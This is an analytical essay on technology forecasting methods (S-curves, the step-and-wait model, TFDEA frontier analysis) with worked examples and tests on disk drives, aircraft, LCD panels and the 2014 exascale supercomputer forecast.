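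Modis offers a theoretical test of whether a technology should have a logistic ceiling. He says that natural growth needs a "species" that can multiply and a limited niche for it to fill. Sales of a new product fit this description reasonably well, but performance doesn't, because a measure such as a lamp's efficiency isn't a population that can multiply. Modis also accepts a good fit to a large section of the curve as evidence in itself, but by the time that much data is available, less of the curve remains to be forecast.

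### The record on real technologies

In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part I*, the first of two papers on the disk-drive industry, Clayton Christensen (1992) accepts the S-curve as a useful description of how one technology replaces another across an industry. He then asks whether it also helps managers in a single firm. The difficulty is that a drive's overall performance depends on both its components and its architecture, which is how the components fit together. Each can improve separately, so managers have to follow both. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the ceiling of one component is the ceiling of the drive.

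*Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (Christensen, 1992) concerns Foster's claim that the attacker has the advantage when an old technology nears its limit. Christensen found that newcomers had this advantage in architectural innovation rather than in new components. So even someone who correctly predicted that a component's performance would level off could not have assumed that a newcomer would take over. However, Christensen was asking how firms should plan, and his history of the industry does not measure forecast errors.

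In 2005, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis reported that technologies advanced in a series of steps more often than along a single S-curve. Their later summary gives the example of gas-discharge lamps, which did not improve for many years and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps. After almost 20 years, gas-discharge lamps improved substantially and regained the lead. A logistic curve fitted during the long standstill would have matched the data very well while putting the ceiling close to the existing record.

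Sood and Tellis then joined two statisticians to turn this observation into a forecasting method. Their step-and-wait model treats progress as a series of steps with flat periods between them. It estimates how large a technology's next step will be and how long it will take to arrive. Both estimates combine the technology's own history with the histories of the others, relying more on the others when the technology has had few steps. To make a forecast, the analyst adds the expected wait to the date of the last step, raises the best performance so far by the expected step, and repeats. For magnetic storage, the average predicted step was about 42% and the average wait 1.25 years. For incandescent lamps, the figures were about 12% and nearly 20 years.

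Sood and colleagues tested the model on 25 of their technologies, with 804 yearly observations. They held back the last five years of each series and predicted them from the earlier years. They compared the model with an exponential, three S-curves, two other models of irregular progress (Gupta and Tobit II), a regression on yearly changes, and a forecast of no change. One of the S-curves was the Bass model, which marketers use to predict sales of new products. For a fair comparison, they also used information from across technologies to fit the smooth curves. Fitting each technology separately generally gave worse results.

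They ran most models with and without facts about each technology, such as the year it entered the market and the number of competing technologies. The median errors in the table appear to be on the natural-log scale used for fitting, where 0.20 is a miss of roughly 20%.

| Forecast | Error without additional facts | Error with additional facts |
|---|---|---|
| Step-and-wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | – |
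| Gupta | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Tobit II | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Regression on yearly changes | – | 0.55 |

Without the additional facts, the logistic's error was much smaller than the exponential's, so allowing for a slowdown did help. But all three S-curves were less accurate than assuming that each technology would stay where it was. Over five years, the logistic typically did slightly worse than that assumption.

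The step-and-wait model did best on this measure, though its lead is less secure than the table suggests. When Sood and colleagues calculated each error as a percentage of the level of performance, the additional facts raised the model's error from 5% to 7%, compared with 6% for the no-change forecast.

The results for individual technologies help explain the model's success. It had the lowest error, or tied for it, on ten of the 25 technologies. In five of those, its error rounds to zero, most likely because the technology did not improve and the model predicted no step within the five years. A no-change forecast would also have had zero error on any technology that did not improve, but Sood and colleagues left it out of this comparison.

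The fast-moving technologies in the sample are the more relevant ones for AI, which is also moving fast. Among the six with the highest growth rates, the step-and-wait model had a lower error than the logistic on three and a higher error on the other three, which is too few cases to tell which model is better. Its error was much lower on wireless data transfer (0.05 against 0.50) but much higher on fibre optics (1.21 against 0.76).

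The test also covers only one five-year period for each technology, too short for a distant ceiling to matter much, and it omits research spending. The people who ran it also invented the step-and-wait model. Even so, the test is better evidence than a good fit to past data.

### Whether successive S-curves can rescue the forecast

Defenders of S-curves attribute improvement beyond a fitted ceiling to a new curve. Modis says that S-curves "cascade": when one technology levels off, another begins a new S-curve where it stopped, and the small curves add up to a larger one. On this view, the gas-discharge lamp did level off, and its later improvement belonged to a second curve.

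An exponential trend is often a reasonable description of past progress across successive S-curves. If each new curve has ten times the ceiling of the last, and the curves follow one another at equal intervals, the best performance to date grows tenfold in each interval. The long trend is then exponential, even though every technology in it has a ceiling. This may be why some trends continue despite repeated predictions that they are about to end.

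A forecaster can use the same idea to explain any outcome, by saying that the S-curve was right if progress stops at the fitted ceiling, or that a new S-curve has begun if progress continues. To predict anything with this defence, the forecaster has to say beforehand when the next curve will start and how high it will go, and the data on the current curve don't provide either number.

Modis partly answers this. He calculates that the best time to introduce a change is when the new process is 3% complete and the old one about 90% complete. For two logistics with the same steepness, this puts the inflection points 5.7/k apart, or 8.2 periods if k is ln 2. One could check such a date against history, but Modis presents it as the optimum timing for a smooth succession, not as a claim that inventions arrive on schedule. His calculation also doesn't give the height of the next curve.

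Another of his arguments makes the defence harder to use. Marketers often asked him what would happen to a forecast if a competitor launched a powerful new product. He replied, sensibly, that competitors had launched many such products during the years covered by the data, so the forecast already allowed for more of them. By the same reasoning, if an ordinary new product exceeds the ceiling, the forecast has failed, and the forecaster can't blame the start of a new curve.

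A forecaster can prevent this by defining the technology before making the forecast. For example, they could predict a ceiling for incandescent lamps and state that a lamp without a heated filament belongs to a different curve. An incandescent lamp that exceeded the ceiling would then refute the forecast, but an LED that did so would not. However, the forecast would no longer cover lighting as a whole, which is what most lamp buyers care about.

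The step-and-wait model comes close to a testable version of the cascade. It doesn't give each step an S-shape, but it predicts the size and timing of the next advance from earlier ones. Its test results give the idea of successive advances some support, though not much more than they give the forecast of no change. The model also has no ceiling. Over many steps, its average growth rate is the average step on the log scale divided by the average wait, so a forecaster who relies on a succession of advances ends up projecting a long exponential trend.

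## Building a frontier and measuring progress in each segment

A forecaster using TFDEA projects an exponential trend from the start. To find its rate, the forecaster measures how far newer products have surpassed each product that once led the market, then calculates how much progress that implies per year.

*R TFDEA Package* (Shott, 2013) presents software for the method in the statistical programming language R. The software's documentation includes an example with seven flash drives that is small enough to work by hand. The forecaster uses the five drives released by 2003 to predict when the other two, D and G, will appear.

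| Drive | Year | Cost | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2001 | 16 | 16 |
| E | 2001 | 40 | 32 |
| B | 2002 | 14 | 32 |
| F | 2002 | 30 | 64 |
| C | 2003 | 8 | 32 |
| D | 2004 | 25 | 128 |
| G | 2004 | 40 | 256 |

### Choosing the measures

For the drives, cost is the input and capacity is the output. Most products have more measures than these two, and data on some important ones may be unavailable. Lim, Runde and Anderson (2013), in *Applying Technology Forecasting to New Product Development Target Setting of LCD Panels*, studied 389 liquid crystal display (LCD) panels released between 1997 and 2012. After interviewing experts at a large manufacturer, they chose screen size, number of pixels and contrast ratio as outputs. They wanted manufacturing cost as an input, but companies keep their costs confidential and calculate them differently. Prices weren't consistently available either,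 so they used weight and frame width, each divided by screen size, as inputs instead.

Dividing by screen size brings back the problem with mixing ratios. A 20-inch panel weighing 4 kg has a ratio of 0.2 kg per inch, and a 60-inch panel weighing 36 kg has a ratio of 0.6 kg per inch. For an equal mix of the two, DEA averages these ratios to get 0.4 kg per inch, but the panels together weigh 40 kg and measure 80 inches, which is 0.5 kg per inch.

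Measures where less is better cause a similar problem when entered as outputs. Lim and Anderson (2016), in *Technology Trajectory Mapping Using Data Envelopment Analysis*, analysed a larger set of panels with eight outputs, including the reciprocals of weight, response time and energy consumption. Reciprocals turn low values into high ones, but they distort the mixes. An equal mix of a 2 kg panel and a 10 kg panel should weigh 6 kg, but averaging their reciprocals gives the equivalent of 3.3 kg. Entering weight as an input avoids this distortion.

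The choice of measures may also explain why two Samsung panels built for outdoor displays got opposite results. In the 2013 study, which left out brightness, a panel released in 2012 was only 8% better than the 2007 frontier. In the 2016 study, which included it, a panel released in 2007 was 51% ahead of the 2012 frontier.

Adding more measures is risky because DEA scores each product with the weights that favour it most. A product can therefore reach the frontier by being best on one measure and poor on all the others, and each extra measure gives products another way to do this. The fighter-jet data have four measures, and all twelve jets up to 1959 were on the frontier when they first flew, so being on the frontier does little to distinguish them.

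*Incorporating Value Judgment in Technology Forecasting Using Data Envelopment Analysis* (Lim and Anderson, 2013) lets the analyst limit these extreme weights. For example, the analyst could require that resolution count for at least half as much as contrast. This brings back some of the judgement that DEA was meant to remove, though a range of weights is easier to defend than an exact figure.

*Forecasting MBT Technologies Using DEA and LR* (2017) uses statistical methods to choose the measures for main battle tanks. Statistics can identify measures that have followed a trend, but not the ones that matter to buyers.

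### Scoring each product

For each product k, the forecaster solves a linear programme that finds the best comparable mix of products:

maximise φ, subject to

Σⱼ λⱼxᵢⱼ ≤ xᵢₖ for every input i

Σⱼ λⱼyᵣⱼ ≥ φyᵣₖ for every output r

Σⱼ λⱼ = 1, and λⱼ ≥ 0 for every product j

Here xᵢⱼ is the amount of input i that product j uses, yᵣⱼ is the amount of output r that it delivers, and λⱼ is its share of the mix. The mix may not use more of any input than product k does. The score φ is the factor by which the mix beats product k on outputs. If φ is 1, product k is on the frontier. If φ is 1.5, the mix delivers at least 50% more of every output than product k does.

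The forecaster solves this problem twice for each product, first with only the products available when it was released and then with all those available at the forecast date. Lim and colleagues combine all these problems into one linear programme that optimises the sum of the scores. This gives the same scores as solving the problems separately, because they share no variables.

At its release in 2001, drive A was the cheaper of the two drives on sale. No mix could match its cost, so its score was 1. By 2003, the frontier consisted of drives C and F. A mix of 64% C and 36% F cost 16, the same as A, and had a capacity of 43.6, so drive A's score was then 43.6/16, or 2.73.

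Requiring the shares to add up to one is called variable returns to scale. It stops the analyst from comparing a small product with a scaled-down copy of a large one. Without this requirement, the model has constant returns to scale, so any product can be scaled up or down. Two copies of C would then cost 16 and hold 64, giving A a score of 4. Constant returns are reasonable if a buyer can use two small drives in place of one large drive. In the LCD study, Lim and colleagues chose variable returns because doubling a panel's inputs would not give a realistic design with double the outputs.

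The choice also affects how many segments there are. Under constant returns, only capacity per unit of cost matters, so drive C is the only drive on the frontier in 2003 and there is only one segment. Under variable returns, drive F is also on the frontier because it has the largest capacity.

The linear programme also assumes that mixes make sense. Someone buying a hundred drives can buy 64 of C and 36 of F, but someone who needs a single drive with a capacity of 43.6 can't buy one for 16. Whether a mix of AI models makes sense also depends on how customers use them. The free disposal hull rules out mixes and gives drive A a score of 2, because the best drive costing 16 or less has a capacity of 32. *Distance Measure Based Judgment and Learning* (Lim, 2023) documents software that includes this method.

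### Turning scores into a rate of change

The forecaster also needs to know how long the progress took. Drive A came out in 2001, but its comparison mix combines drives from 2002 and 2003. The effective date is the average release date of the products in the mix, weighted by their shares:

Eₖ = Σⱼ λⱼtⱼ

where tⱼ is the release date of product j. If the shares don't add up to one, as under constant returns, the forecaster divides by their sum. For drive A, the effective date is 2002.6.

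The rate of change for product k is then

γₖ = φₖ^(1/(Eₖ − tₖ))

where φₖ is its score at the forecast date. The forecaster calculates this only for products that were on the frontier at their release and that newer products have since surpassed. In the example, these are drives A, B and E.

| Drive | Comparison mix | Score in 2003 | Effective date | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64% C, 36% F | 2.73 | 2002.6 | 1.85 |
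| B | 73% C, 27% F | 1.27 | 2002.7 | 1.39 |
| E | 100% F | 2.00 | 2002.0 | 2.00 |

The average rate is 1.75, or 75% a year. This leaves out some progress because the score includes only capacity. F has twice the capacity of E, but it also costs 10 less.

Sometimes different mixes give the same score but have different effective dates. In Lim and colleagues' example from earlier, the future design delivers 10 units of output and the best existing mix delivers 6. Two different pairs of products can deliver those 6 units, one with an effective date of 2010.4 and the other with about 2008.5. At 15% progress a year, the design would arrive in about 2014 based on the first pair, or about 2012 based on the second.

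Such ties affected five of the 19 fighter jets and nine of the 28 airliners in the data. Without a rule for breaking them, the forecast depends on which mix the software returns. On the fighter data, one program gave an average error of 4.01 years and two others gave 3.86.

Their remedy is to solve the problem in two stages. The first stage finds the scores, and the second holds them fixed while choosing the mix with the earliest or latest effective date. A forecaster can run both versions and report the dates as a range. Combining the stages by giving the dates a tiny weight, such as a millionth, can cause numerical errors.

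The average also leaves out every leader that no later product has surpassed. Boeing's 747-400 entered service in 1989 and was still on the frontier in 2007. Those 18 years are evidence of slow progress in its segment, but they don't lower the average, so the estimated rate is too high.

An effective date can fall before the product's own release. The 777-200ER was on the frontier when it came out in 1997, and by 2007 a mix of older and newer planes was 1% better. The average date of that mix was 1995.8, so the formula gave a rate of 0.992, which implies decline even though the plane had been surpassed. Shott's code drops such products. This removes a meaningless number, but every remaining rate is then above 1, so the average is also above 1 even if the technology has stopped improving.

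His code also discards rates above 10, which usually occur when the effective date is just after the release. For example, if a mix is 10% better and its effective date is two weeks later, the formula gives a yearly rate of nearly 12.

### Dating a future design

To predict when a design will arrive, the forecaster scores it against the products available at the forecast date, leaving the design itself out of the mix. A design that beats the frontier has a score below 1. Its predicted arrival is

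date = E + ln(1/φ) / ln γ

where E is the effective date of its comparison mix. For Lim and colleagues' design, φ is 6/10 and γ is 1.15, so the frontier needs 3.66 years to catch up.

Drive D costs 25. A mix of 23% C and 77% F costs the same and has a capacity of 56.7, so D's capacity of 128 is 2.26 times as high. The mix has an effective date of 2002.2, and a frontier growing at 75% a year takes another 1.5 years to reach D, so the forecast for D is 2003.7. Drive G has four times the capacity of F and should arrive in 2004.5. D and G both appeared in 2004.

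The original version of TFDEA dates the whole frontier to the time of the forecast. In the example, this lowers drive E's rate from 2.00 to 1.41, because its progress is spread over two years instead of one. The average rate falls to 1.45, and the forecasts move to 2005.2 for D and 2006.8 for G. Using a fixed date counts the time since the latest advance as part of the time the advance took. Effective dates avoid this but can put a forecast in the past.

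A design that uses less of an input than every existing product may have no score. Suppose someone proposes a drive with a cost of 5 and a capacity of 64. The cheapest drive on sale costs 8, so no mix of existing drives can match the design's cost, and the linear programme has no solution.

Lim (2018), in *Technology Forecasting Using DEA in the Presence of Infeasibility*, extends TFDEA to assign dates to these designs. The extended model gives the same results as the ordinary one whenever the ordinary one has a solution, and Lim reports that it gave reasonable forecasts for LCD panels that the ordinary model could not forecast. Alternatively, the forecaster can give every product the same constant input, as in the fighter study. An output-oriented model then always has a solution, but it no longer accounts for differences in cost.

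Designs that are far ahead on only one measure are also hard to date. Suppose a jet has five times the payload of any existing jet and the same top speed as the fastest. Its score is at most 0.2, because a mix of existing jets can match only a fifth of its payload. At the 6.9% a year that the fighter data imply, TFDEA would predict the jet in about 24 years, the time it takes for every measure to improve fivefold. But a maker who only wants more payload may build it much sooner. In the LCD study, a Samsung panel had a frame 7.65 mm wide when comparable panels had frames of about 51 mm. TFDEA predicted it for 2013, but it came out in 2009.

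A single wrong entry can also spoil the forecast, because the most extreme products define the frontier. If someone records drive F's capacity as 128 instead of 64, the average rate rises to 2.89 and the predicted dates for D and G become 2002.4 and 2002.7. Both dates are before 2003, but the forecaster knows that neither drive existed by then.

Lim's software includes a check that ranks products by their distance from the centre of the data and by default marks the most distant 10%. A real breakthrough will also be marked, so the forecaster should verify the marked products before removing any. For the LCD study, Lim and colleagues checked suspicious figures against a second source and dropped only those they couldn't confirm.

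### Estimating a rate for each segment

In the earlier example of two chip families, the large chips improve by 10% a year and the low-power chips by 60%, an average of 35%. At their own rates, the large chips will be 21% better than today's in two years, and the low-power chips will be 2.56 times as good as today's. A forecast using the average rate would give less than eight months for the large chips to reach that level and 3.1 years for the low-power chips.

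The segmented version of TFDEA keeps the scores and the effective dates but combines the rates differently. Each product j on the frontier gets a local rate of change:

local rate of j = Σₖ λₖⱼγₖ / Σₖ λₖⱼ

The sums run over the superseded products k, and λₖⱼ is the share of product j in k's comparison mix. A superseded product therefore counts most towards the segment whose leader has the largest share of that product's mix.

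A future design d then gets an individual rate, which averages the local rates according to the design's own comparison mix:

individual rate of d = Σⱼ λdⱼ × (local rate of j) / Σⱼ λdⱼ

where λdⱼ is the share of product j in d's mix. The individual rate replaces γ in the formula for the arrival date.

In the drive example, drive C's local rate is 1.60, the weighted average of the rates from A (1.85, with a weight of 0.64) and B (1.39, with a weight of 0.73). Drive F's local rate also includes E, with a weight of 1, and is 1.86. Large drives have therefore improved faster than cheap ones. Drive D's mix is 23% C and 77% F, so its individual rate is 1.81. Drive G's mix is entirely F, so its individual rate is 1.86.

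The table compares these forecasts with the results of the other choices above. "No mixes" means the free disposal hull, which produces a tie in this example because drives B and C have the same capacity but different dates.

| Method | Rate of change | Drive D | Drive G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 1.75 | 2003.7 | 2004.5 |
| Local rates | 1.81 for D, 1.86 for G | 2003.6 | 2004.2 |
| Average rate, frontier dated to 2003 | 1.45 | 2005.2 | 2006.8 |
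| Average rate, constant returns to scale | 1.88 | 2003.4 | 2003.7 |
| Average rate, no mixes, earliest dates | 2.00 | 2004.0 | 2004.0 |
| Average rate, no mixes, latest dates | 1.71 | 2005.6 | 2004.6 |

Using local rates changes the forecasts by at most about a quarter of a year, while the other choices change them by up to 2.3 years. The data include only the year of release, so we can't tell whether the local rates did better than the average here. Local rates matter more when segments differ as much as the two chip families do.

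Local rates also rest on less evidence than the average rate. In the LCD study, 30 superseded panels provided rates for a frontier of seven, or about four for each segment. In the fighter data, six superseded jets provided rates for a frontier of six. With so few products, one unusual product can determine a local rate. If drive F's rate had come from drive B alone, the forecaster would have used 1.39 and expected drive G in 2006.2. Using only drive E, the rate would have been 2.00 and the forecast 2004.0.

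Some frontier products appear in no superseded product's mix and therefore have no local rate. Shott's code gives them the average rate. Lim's software ignores them and uses the average only if no product in a design's mix has a local rate. The code for this is in *R/roc.dea.R*, which calculates the local rates, and *R/target.arrival.dea.R*, which dates the designs.

The two programs can therefore give different results. Suppose half of a design's mix has a local rate of 1.6, the other half has no local rate, and the average rate is 1.2. Shott's code uses 1.4 and Lim's uses 1.6. For a design twice as good as the frontier, these rates give 2.1 and 1.5 years, respectively. Forecasters are now more likely to use Lim's version because CRAN (2018), the main public library of R software, archived Shott's package at his request.

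Neither program adjusts for the greater uncertainty of a local rate based on only one or two products. A forecaster could do this by blending the local rate with the average rate, giving the local rate more weight as the number of superseded products grows. Similarly, the step-and-wait model uses other technologies' histories when a technology has few steps of its own.

### Tests on aircraft and screens

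Inman, Anderson and Harmon (2006) published the fighter-jet comparison in a journal article, *Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982*, and reported that TFDEA predicted first flights better than regression did. When Lim and colleagues reran the TFDEA forecasts, the average error was 4.4 years using the latest effective dates and 3.7 years using the earliest. But choosing the earliest dates because they did better on these seven jets would mean using the known first-flight dates to improve the forecast.

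TFDEA predicts when the frontier will reach a design's level of performance, so a product that comes out behind the frontier will seem late even if the prediction was right. In one of the misses, TFDEA predicted the F16 for 1971.8, but it first flew in 1974. By then, other new jets had moved the frontier about 8% beyond it.

TFDEA did worse on airliners. Lim and colleagues used planes released up to 2007 to predict the release dates of four later ones. Their average error was 5.2 years using the earliest dates and 6.3 years using the latest. They predicted that the 787-9 would be released in 2022 or 2024, although its expected release was 2013.

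The estimated rate of change for planes was only about 0.2% a year, so the predicted dates are very sensitive to the scores. A 1% difference in a plane's score moves its predicted arrival by almost five years, while the same difference moves a drive's predicted arrival by about a week, because drives improved by 75% a year.

Another weakness of the airliner data that come with Lim's software is that they record fuel efficiency on a logarithmic scale. Ratios of logarithms depend on the unit, just as ratios of ECI scores depend on where the zero is. If efficiency doubles from 20 to 40 passenger-kilometres per litre, its logarithm grows by 23%. If efficiency is measured per US gallon, the same improvement raises the logarithm by only 16%, and TFDEA treats the two as different amounts of progress. The logarithm also makes the gains in fuel efficiency look small, which may partly explain the low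 rate.

The LCD study had the lowest average error and the largest sample. Lim and colleagues used panels released up to 2007 to estimate a rate of 17% a year, and their forecasts for later panels missed by 1.9 years on average. But 76 of the 85 panels came out later than predicted. Lim and colleagues attribute this to a slowdown in the industry, which would mean the rate changed after 2007. Another possible cause is that the test included panels that were behind the frontier when they came out. Testing only panels that were at the frontier when released would help separate the two explanations.

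The reported error is probably also too low. Lim and colleagues chose among several versions of the model partly by their accuracy on the later panels, so those panels were no longer a fair test. They also remark that deleting the outdoor panel released in 2012, one of the worst misses, would have no effect except to lower the average error. The panel does serve a different market, but a forecaster should set the rules for excluding products before seeing which forecasts fail.

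An average error of two or four years is also less impressive when the test covers only five or fifteen years. All the later LCD panels came out between 2008 and 2012, so guessing 2010 for every panel would have missed by two years at most. Guessing 1974 for all seven fighters gives an average error of 3.9 years, within the range of the TFDEA results. Nobody could have chosen these years in advance without knowing when the test products came out.

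The main evidence for the segmented method is still Lim and Anderson's rolling-origin test, in which local rates did better than the single average. However, the test compares two versions of TFDEA, so it doesn't show whether either would beat a simpler method. It also doesn't show that local rates are worth using on a frontier where each segment has only one or two superseded products.

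## A completed test: the 2014 forecast of exascale supercomputers

In the fighter-jet and LCD tests, the products whose introduction dates TFDEA had to predict were already on the market when the analysts ran the method. In 2014, Lim and colleagues used it to forecast when an exascale supercomputer, which performs a billion billion operations per second (one exaflop), could arrive. Nobody had officially built one yet. They concluded that one could arrive between early 2021 and late 2022. The first on the official record arrived in May 2022.

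### The forecast

That official record is the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. It measures speed on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a benchmark in which the machine solves a large system of linear equations. The list also gives each machine's number of processor cores and, for most of the largest machines, the power they draw. The table shows the four fastest machines on the list at about the time of the forecast. A petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop, and a gigaflop is a billion operations per second.

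| Machine | Design | Speed (petaflops) | Power (megawatts) | Gigaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 | Intel processors with Intel accelerators | 33.9 | 17.8 | 1.90 |
| Titan | Cray, AMD processors with NVIDIA accelerators | 17.6 | 8.2 | 2.14 |
| Sequoia | IBM Blue Gene, PowerPC processors | 17.2 | 7.9 | 2.18 |
| K computer | Fujitsu processors, no accelerators | 10.5 | 12.7 | 0.83 |

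At Tianhe-2's efficiency, an exaflop would have taken more than 500 megawatts. The usual goal was 20 megawatts, which came from a 2008 study for DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Frontier vs the Exascale Report* (Kogge and Dally, 2022), by two members of the study group, revisits that work. An exaflop at 20 megawatts is 50 gigaflops per watt, about 23 times what Titan and Sequoia achieved, and the forecast required the same gain.

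Lim and colleagues treated exascale as a goal with three parts: speed, energy efficiency and parallelism (keeping a huge number of cores busy at once). They used TFDEA to estimate rates of change for hybrid, multicore and manycore systems, and found that hybrid and manycore systems could reach the goal in the forecast period. The two candidates were a Cray hybrid with Intel processors and an IBM Blue Gene machine.

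The official target at the time was 2020, which they thought was technically risky. They estimated that the need for efficiency would delay exascale by up to four years compared with the existing trend in speed.

### The rival forecasts

A popular prediction, based on the trend in speed, was that exascale computers would arrive in 2018. Olds (2012), in *Exascale by 2018*, compared this with past growth and found that speed would have to rise by about 115% a year to meet that date. Growth from gigaflop to teraflop machines had averaged 87.5% a year, and at that rate an exaflop machine would arrive in mid-2019. Growth from teraflops to petaflops had averaged 78% a year, from which Olds calculated late 2020, although compounding from the K computer's speed gives late 2019. He expected exascale before the end of 2020, but warned that his calculation ignored the problems of housing, powering and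 cooling such a machine.

Saunders (2013), in *June 2013 Exascalar*, combined speed and efficiency in a single index. The index's trend, extended forward, reached the exascale mark near April 2019. A gain in speed can hide a loss of efficiency in this index. Tianhe-2 was slightly less efficient than the previous leader, but it was so much faster that the index still rose. Saunders, who worked on data-centre efficiency at Intel, warned that power costs would make the trend harder to maintain.

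Wu Feng, who founded the Green500 ranking of supercomputers by energy efficiency, forecast how much power an exascale machine would need rather than when one would arrive. In a 2013 AIwire interview, *Green500 Founder on Getting to Exascale*, he extrapolated from the most efficient machines and estimated that an exaflop would take 300 to 400 megawatts. At a million dollars per megawatt per year, he said, a 330-megawatt machine would cost about $330 million a year to run.

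### The outcome

Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the machine that passed an exaflop. TOP500 (2022) gives its speed as 1.102 exaflops and its power draw as 21.1 megawatts. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which had bought Cray in 2019, built it with AMD processors and accelerators.

Frontier's efficiency was 52.2 gigaflops per watt, second on the Green500. A single test rack of the same design ranked first at 62.7, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2022). Oak Ridge's announcement, OLCF's *Frontier supercomputer debuts as world’s fastest, breaking exascale barrier* (2022), gives the rack's figure as Frontier's, which overstates the full machine's efficiency by a fifth.

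Two Chinese machines may have been the first to reach an exaflop. The ITIF think tank report *A New Frontier* (2022) says that they may have done so in 2021, but that nobody formally submitted them to the TOP500. Tom's Hardware's *AMD-Powered Frontier Supercomputer Breaks the Exascale Barrier, Now Fastest in the World* attributes the lack of a submission to political tension between China and the United States, and mentions doubts that the machines reached an exaflop on 64-bit numbers. The number format matters here, as it does for single chips. Frontier reached 6.86 exaflops on a benchmark that allows shorter numbers.

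### The date

The table compares the forecasts with Frontier's result.

| Forecast | Predicted date | Compared with May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed trend, as examined by Olds | 2018 | About four years early |
| Combined index, Saunders | April 2019 | Three years early |
| Official US target | 2020 | About two years early |
| Bet by Olds | By the end of 2020 | At least 17 months early |
| TFDEA, Lim and colleagues | Early 2021 to late 2022 | Within the range |

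Counting the Chinese machines would move the outcome to 2021. TFDEA would still do best, though the bet by Olds would be much closer.

The speed forecasts failed because the trend in speed had a change point in 2013, after which growth slowed. Roadrunner, the first petaflop machine, appeared in June 2008, and five years later Tianhe-2 was 33 times as fast. The next 33-fold gain, from Tianhe-2 to Frontier, took nine years. Tianhe-2 still led the TOP500 list in November 2015, at its original speed (TOP500 (2015)). Kogge and Dally also date the change to 2013, and they estimate that Frontier arrived four years later than the earlier trend implied.

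A machine's speed is its power draw multiplied by its efficiency, so we can split each gain in speed into changes in power and efficiency. Roadrunner's power draw, 2.345 megawatts, comes from Semiconductor Engineering (2023).

| Period | Gain in speed | Gain in power draw | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner to Tianhe-2, five years | 33 times | 7.6 times | 4.3 times |
| Tianhe-2 to Frontier, nine years | 33 times | 1.2 times | 27 times |

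Efficiency kept improving, by about 34% a year in the first period and about 45% in the second. But up to 2013 the record machines had also been getting faster by drawing much more power, and that growth nearly stopped at around 20 megawatts. A forecaster had to look at power as well as speed to see the slowdown coming. A single line through the whole period would hide the slowdown too. Semiconductor Engineering fits growth of 56% a year to the top speeds from 2008 to 2023, although the actual rate was about 100% at first and less than 50% later.

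### The power

Frontier drew slightly more than 20 megawatts but ran slightly faster than an exaflop, so it used 19.1 megawatts per exaflop. It was 24 times as efficient as Titan, exceeding the 23-fold gain within the forecast period.

This supports the forecast less than it seems to, because the forecast and the machine's design both started from 20 megawatts. Geist, the chief technology officer of Oak Ridge's computing facility, recalls that vendors received that figure as a goal. TFDEA contributed the date by which engineers would meet it.

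Feng's estimate was at least 14 times too high, but he gave no date for it. An exaflop at 300 to 400 megawatts means 2.5 to 3.3 gigaflops per watt, only a little better than Titan. His figure is best understood as a warning about how much power an exaflop would need without a large gain in efficiency, and he said he hoped new technology would bring the power down.

### The route

The forecast was right that a hybrid could reach exascale, and right about Cray, if we count HPE's Cray division. It was wrong about Intel. The Blue Gene candidate never reached exascale, and IBM's later record-holder, Summit, was a hybrid with NVIDIA accelerators.

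Feng had already pointed out in 2013 that almost all of the 50 most efficient machines were either Blue Gene systems or hybrids, so the hybrid prediction picked one of the obvious candidates. But hybrids had only recently become obvious. Kogge and Dally list them among the designs that the 2008 study missed. Doug Kothe, who directed the US exascale software project, says in OLCF's *The Road to Exascale* (2021) that when Titan appeared in 2012, he doubted that the whole community expected its design to become the basis for exascale.

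The most successful machine without accelerators was Japan's Fugaku, which led the TOP500 from 2020 until Frontier replaced it. It reached 442 petaflops with 48-core processors at 14.8 gigaflops per watt. At that efficiency, an exaflop machine would have drawn about 68 megawatts. Accelerators therefore seem to have been important for reaching 20 megawatts, at least by 2022.

The forecast was nearly right about Intel. According to DatacenterDynamics, Aurora, which used Cray technology and had Intel as its main contractor, was due to be installed shortly before Frontier. Aurora was repeatedly delayed, and AMD reached exascale first. AMD's recovery in supercomputing began only in 2017, according to insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022), so performance data from 2014 could not have shown it. A frontier segment records only which firm's products have led so far,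 so it can't be used to predict which firm will miss a deadline.

### What one success can show

A range of nearly two years is fairly easy to hit by luck. Someone in 2014 who picked a two-year period at random from the following decade would have been right about one time in five. The same research group's TFDEA forecast for the 787-9 airliner was off by about ten years, so the exascale result does not show that TFDEA is usually this accurate.

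Comparing TFDEA with the speed forecasts also doesn't show which part of the method helped. A forecaster could have ignored frontiers and segments, assumed a limit of 20 megawatts, and extrapolated the efficiency of the fastest machine. Efficiency grew by 43% a year from Roadrunner to Titan, and at that rate it would have reached 50 gigaflops per watt in 2021. Using Tianhe-2 as the latest point gives 2024. The first date is too early and the second too late, but both are closer than 2018. The decision to include power explains most of TFDEA's advantage here. The segments may have improved the forecast further by separating Titan's route from Tianhe-2's or the K computer's, but one machine is too little evidence to say.

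Still, Lim and colleagues published the forecast more than seven years before the outcome, so they could not have adjusted it after seeing the answer.

### Whether funding set the date

A supercomputer of this size has few possible buyers, nearly all of them governments. Bell (2015), in *Supercomputers The Amazing Race*, says government funding played the critical role in the development of supercomputers. If so, the forecast may have got the date right for the wrong reason.

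Oak Ridge's history in OLCF supports this suspicion, describing finding the money as the trickiest step. Several early alliances between the national laboratories failed or merged. The Department of Energy set up programmes with chip makers and system builders in 2012, started the software project in 2016, and announced up to $1.8 billion for exascale hardware only in 2018.

An exaflop was also possible earlier at a higher price. Kogge and Dally calculate that a machine 6.7 times the size of Summit could have reached it in 2018, drawing about 67 megawatts. At Feng's rate of $1 million per megawatt per year, the power would have cost $67 million a year, compared with $21 million for Frontier. Feng also expected machines to lose efficiency as they grow, so 67 megawatts may be too low. The people who predicted 2018 were thus roughly right about what was technically possible but overestimated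 what a government would pay.

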